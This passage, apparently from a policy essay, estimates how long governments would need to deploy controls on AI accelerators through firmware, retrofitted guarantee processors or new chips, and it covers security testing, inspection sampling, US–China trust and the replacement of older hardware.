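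*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a more optimistic estimate for one retrofit, which it says engineers could probably design and test in under two years. None of the three estimates is for a crash programme with unlimited money, and none includes the time a government would spend deciding what it wanted.

### What urgency could shorten

Software and firmware need no factory, so how quickly they can be deployed depends on writing the code, testing it and getting owners to install it. AI coding tools and more engineers could make the writing considerably faster. Testing is harder to rush, because a bad update could stop a large part of the world's AI hardware at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A careful manufacturer would update a few thousand accelerators first and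 wait before expanding the rollout.

The main weakness of this route is that it depends on owners installing the update. Many chips block a return to older firmware, but only after they have been updated. A manufacturer can refuse to support chips that haven't been updated, and a regulator can make updates a condition of an export licence. Neither can do much about an owner who disconnects the machines and keeps the old firmware, so a firmware programme would also need inspectors.

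A retrofit would not need the most advanced factories, and engineers could use programmable hardware to test early versions of its processor on real servers within months. With open-source security processors such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, they would not have to design the most sensitive part from scratch. A government could pay several companies to develop rival devices, as the US Navy did with tubes for the proximity fuze. It could also order large numbers of devices before testing ended, because scrapping them would cost far less than scrapping accelerators. Priority orders would help with circuit boards and other ordinary electronics. The enclosure may be harder, because it has to let heat out and allow repairs without giving an attacker a way in.

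Installing the devices could take longer than making them. Suppose a government wants to retrofit two million accelerators in 250,000 servers. If two technicians need an hour per server to plug in a device, the job takes 500,000 hours of labour, and 1,000 technicians working 40 hours a week could finish in about three months. If they need a full day per server to fit an enclosure, the job takes four million hours, which would take the same workforce almost two years, or 4,000 technicians about six months. Differences between servers would add delay, as differences between mine-resistant trucks did when the US Navy had to work out 27 layouts for the equipment in them.

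For new silicon, the best plan would be to add controls to an accelerator already in production at an established manufacturer. OpenAI took nine months to reach tape-out with a new chip, Jalapeño, so nine months should be enough to design and verify a change to an existing one. Fabrication and packaging would take about six months. If a government paid to build up production during testing, and this stage took nine months, the total would be 24 months. A serious flaw that sent the design back through the factory would add about eight months, making it 32. Few chips succeed on the first attempt, so 32 months is the safer assumption.

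More money would help mainly with the build-up, because the government could pay other customers to give up factory space, packaging lines and memory. AI design tools could shorten the first nine months further, as long as the haste did not mean the chip had to go through the factory again.

These rough estimates combine the stages above with the time other programmes took. They assume that the government has already decided what to build.

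| Route | Rushed time to useful numbers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting software on the newest chips | Under 1 year | Owners who refuse or cheat |
| Firmware licences | 1–2 years | Chips that never get the update |
| Retrofit | 2–2.5 years | Security testing; access to data centres |
| New silicon | 2–3 years, plus replacement | Fabrication; security testing; older chips |

The retrofit figure allows 18 months for design and testing and six to 12 for installation.

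### Using the Defense Production Act with Nvidia

One proposal for speeding up new chips is to use the Defense Production Act with Nvidia. A priority order for governed accelerators could put them first in line for parts made in the United States, but it would help less in Taiwan, where the Act has no force.

A priority order does not work well for a product that doesn't exist, because federal rules generally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. The government would probably need a separate agreement with Nvidia to develop the chip. The Act could still help, because it gives competitors some protection from antitrust law when they cooperate under an approved agreement. Nvidia, AMD and Google could use that protection to develop one security design together, so testers would only have to examine one design rather than three.

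The larger problem is that a priority order only determines who gets chips first, so other customers could still buy ordinary ones. If the government ordered a million governed accelerators, Nvidia could use the rest of its capacity to make ordinary accelerators. The Act also lets the president allocate scarce goods, and in April 2020 the government used this power to keep masks and gloves in the country. Using it to stop the sale of ordinary accelerators would go much further, and companies would probably challenge it in court. A new law or a rule on sales would more reliably ensure that every new accelerator is governed.

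### Security testing

Security testing could easily become the longest stage, and money can shorten only part of it, such as testing for false alarms. If an enclosure wrongly disables one accelerator in 1,000 each year, a data centre with 100,000 of them loses 100 a year, each worth tens of thousands of dollars. By a statistical rule of thumb for random failures, engineers need about 3,000 chip-years without a false alarm to show that the annual rate is probably below one in 1,000. They could run 3,000 chips for a year or 6,000 for six months, so a government could shorten this test by paying for more chips.

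How long the rest of the testing takes depends partly on how secure the chip has to be. Ansari distinguishes attacks by commercial companies, well-resourced groups outside government, and national governments, which could spend far more on defeating the controls. No enclosure is likely to keep a determined government out forever, so Ansari recommends the standard that international nuclear inspectors use, which requires equipment to reveal tampering rather than prevent it.

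This makes the problem much easier if inspectors can visit. Suppose a country has 100,000 accelerators and would have to open 5,000 of them to train a forbidden model. If inspectors check n chips at random and can recognise a broken seal, their chance of finding no tampered chip is:

chance of missing the violation ≈ (1 − 5,000/100,000)ⁿ = 0.95ⁿ

With 90 chips, this is about 1%. Inspectors would have to choose the chips themselves and arrive without much warning. They would also need a complete list of the country's chips, since the calculation doesn't cover any that are hidden.

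Sampling does not help with flaws that leave no physical trace. A design error might let an owner falsify reports, and the same error would be in every copy. A stolen key might let one device pose as another. Somebody at a factory or in the supply chain might weaken the chips before they reach a customer. Testers cannot reliably quantify these risks, just as they could not for the first nuclear locks.

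A government could still save time by having testers attack the design files and a programmable-hardware prototype while engineers prepare the real chip. It could pay several independent teams, offer rewards for finding flaws, and use AI agents to search the code. It could also keep the security circuits few and simple and put rules that may change in firmware, which engineers can correct after delivery, unlike a finished circuit.

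Eventually officials would have to accept the chip without knowing it was safe. For domestic regulation, a reasonable compromise would be a fixed testing period, perhaps six months, followed by limited use and more testing. This would be riskier if governments had already given up other safeguards, such as inspections, because they were relying on the new chips.

### Trust between rival states

A chip that satisfies American testers might not satisfy Chinese ones. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Chinese officials would have more reason for suspicion if an American company rushed out a chip that really could send out information about its owner or shut itself down. American officials would feel the same about controls on a Chinese chip.

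Petrie and Aarne try to solve this with a design that anyone can inspect. Their system would show whether an owner had kept to an agreement, but would not reveal the owner's models or data. Its rules could change only if enough of the parties named in advance approved. That would stop one government from secretly adding new restrictions, but it could also delay an urgent repair. If both governments had to approve every update, either could block a fix for a flaw it was exploiting.

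A factory could make something slightly different from the published design, so each government would want to choose finished devices at random, take them apart and compare them with that design. This is difficult for an advanced accelerator with tens of billions of transistors but easier for a small guarantee processor made on an older process, which is a strong argument for a retrofit. Chinese factories could also make such a processor, and owners could add it to Chinese accelerators or to older Nvidia chips that China already has.

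Agreeing on governed chips could take longer than engineering them. The American government needed about 18 months to decide on locks for its own nuclear weapons. Two rival governments would have to settle what the chips report, who inspects them and what happens after a violation. A severe crisis might speed up the talks, but it could also make each government more determined to keep its unrestricted chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that inspections can often replace technology that is not ready. In an emergency, governments might therefore do better to agree on inspections first and negotiate the chip's design while inspectors are at work.

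### How long replacement takes

Once every new accelerator is governed, the older ones become a smaller share of the total. If the total doubles every D months, the ungoverned share after t months is:

ungoverned share = 2^(−t/D)

Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total for Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. In early 2026, it estimated that the total for all the main chip designers had been doubling about every seven months. The table compares both rates with a case in which the total doubles every ten months until the change and output stays flat afterward.

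| Months after the change | Doubling every 10 months | Doubling every 7 months | Flat output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44% | 30% | 55% |
| 24 | 19% | 9% | 38% |
| 33 | 10% | 4% | 30% |
| 60 | 2% | 0.3% | 19% |
| 130 | Almost none | Almost none | 10% |

The case of flat chip output matters because a frightened government might restrict chip production or data centre construction. With a doubling time of ten months, new chips initially add about 7% to the existing stock each month. If output stays at that level, it takes 130 months, almost 11 years, to add nine times the original stock and bring the ungoverned share down to 10%. If output falls by half, it takes nearly 22 years. A slowdown might be worthwhile for other reasons, but it would slow the rise in the governed share.

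These figures assume that nobody discards old chips. If owners retire every accelerator after five years, the ungoverned share falls to 10% after about 53 months, even if output stays flat. Governments could shorten this time further by buying and destroying old chips.

At Jalapeño's pace, the first governed accelerators would reach high volume after 34 months. If the stock of chips doubled every ten months, replacement would take another 33 months, for a total of about five and a half years. If it doubled every seven months, replacement would take 23 months and the total would be under five years. But faster growth also means more ungoverned chips before the change. In the first 34 months, the stock would grow about 11-fold with a ten-month doubling time and 29-fold with a seven-month one.

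The percentages can also make replacement look more effective than it is. If the ungoverned share falls to 10% because the total has grown tenfold, there are still as many ungoverned chips as on the day of the change. A group that could have used them to train a dangerous model still can, and better training methods may let it do more with the same hardware. Replacement works well for governing most AI activity or keeping older chips from competing at the frontier, but to stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of capability, governments also have to retrofit, guard or remove the old chips.

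Coverage is also limited if some manufacturers do not take part. If 20% of new computing power is ungoverned, perhaps because China makes its own chips outside any agreement, the ungoverned share of all computing power is still 28% after 33 months and never falls below 20%.

### Preparations that would save the most time

Building dormant controls into ordinary accelerators before a crisis would save the most time, because older chips would be replaced before it began. The controls might include secure counters, a protected key for each chip and a connection for a guarantee processor, all inactive until a law or treaty required them. If every chip made in the three years before the crisis had these controls, and the world's AI computing power doubled every ten months, about 92% of that computing power would have them when the crisis began. A government could then activate them in months instead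 of starting a programme that would take five years or more.

There are serious objections to dormant controls. Customers would be buying chips that somebody might one day restrict, and a government could misuse the controls without any crisis. Attackers would have years to study them, though so would independent testers. The controls would be much easier to defend if their design were public and no single company or government could activate them. Petrie and Aarne wanted a system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies plan to build before 2030. Newly designed chips can no longer meet that date, since a rushed programme that began now would not produce useful numbers of them before the end of 2028.

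A tested retrofit would probably save the next most time, between one and two years. It would also cover older chips, which dormant controls in new chips cannot. Governments could fund a few competing prototypes now, have outside teams attack them, and install the ones that withstand the attacks in some working data centres. This would cost little compared with the accelerators being protected. The security testing is the most valuable part, because it takes months that a government cannot make up later by spending more.

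An agreed specification, including what would trigger the use of the controls, might save a year or more. Officials could test it in exercises and revise it as AI changes. At the same time, they could prepare contracts that specify who pays if a retrofit damages a customer's accelerators. A dispute over liability delayed Britain's ventilator programme by weeks when ventilators were urgently needed.

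Governments also need a register of accelerators, with their owners and locations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists tracking existing chips among the tasks that have to start early, and Nvidia's location software and the Chip Security Act could both contribute to the register. Inspectors could use it from the first day of a crisis, even if no governed accelerator ever went into production. Technicians would also need it to locate existing chips once a retrofit was ready.
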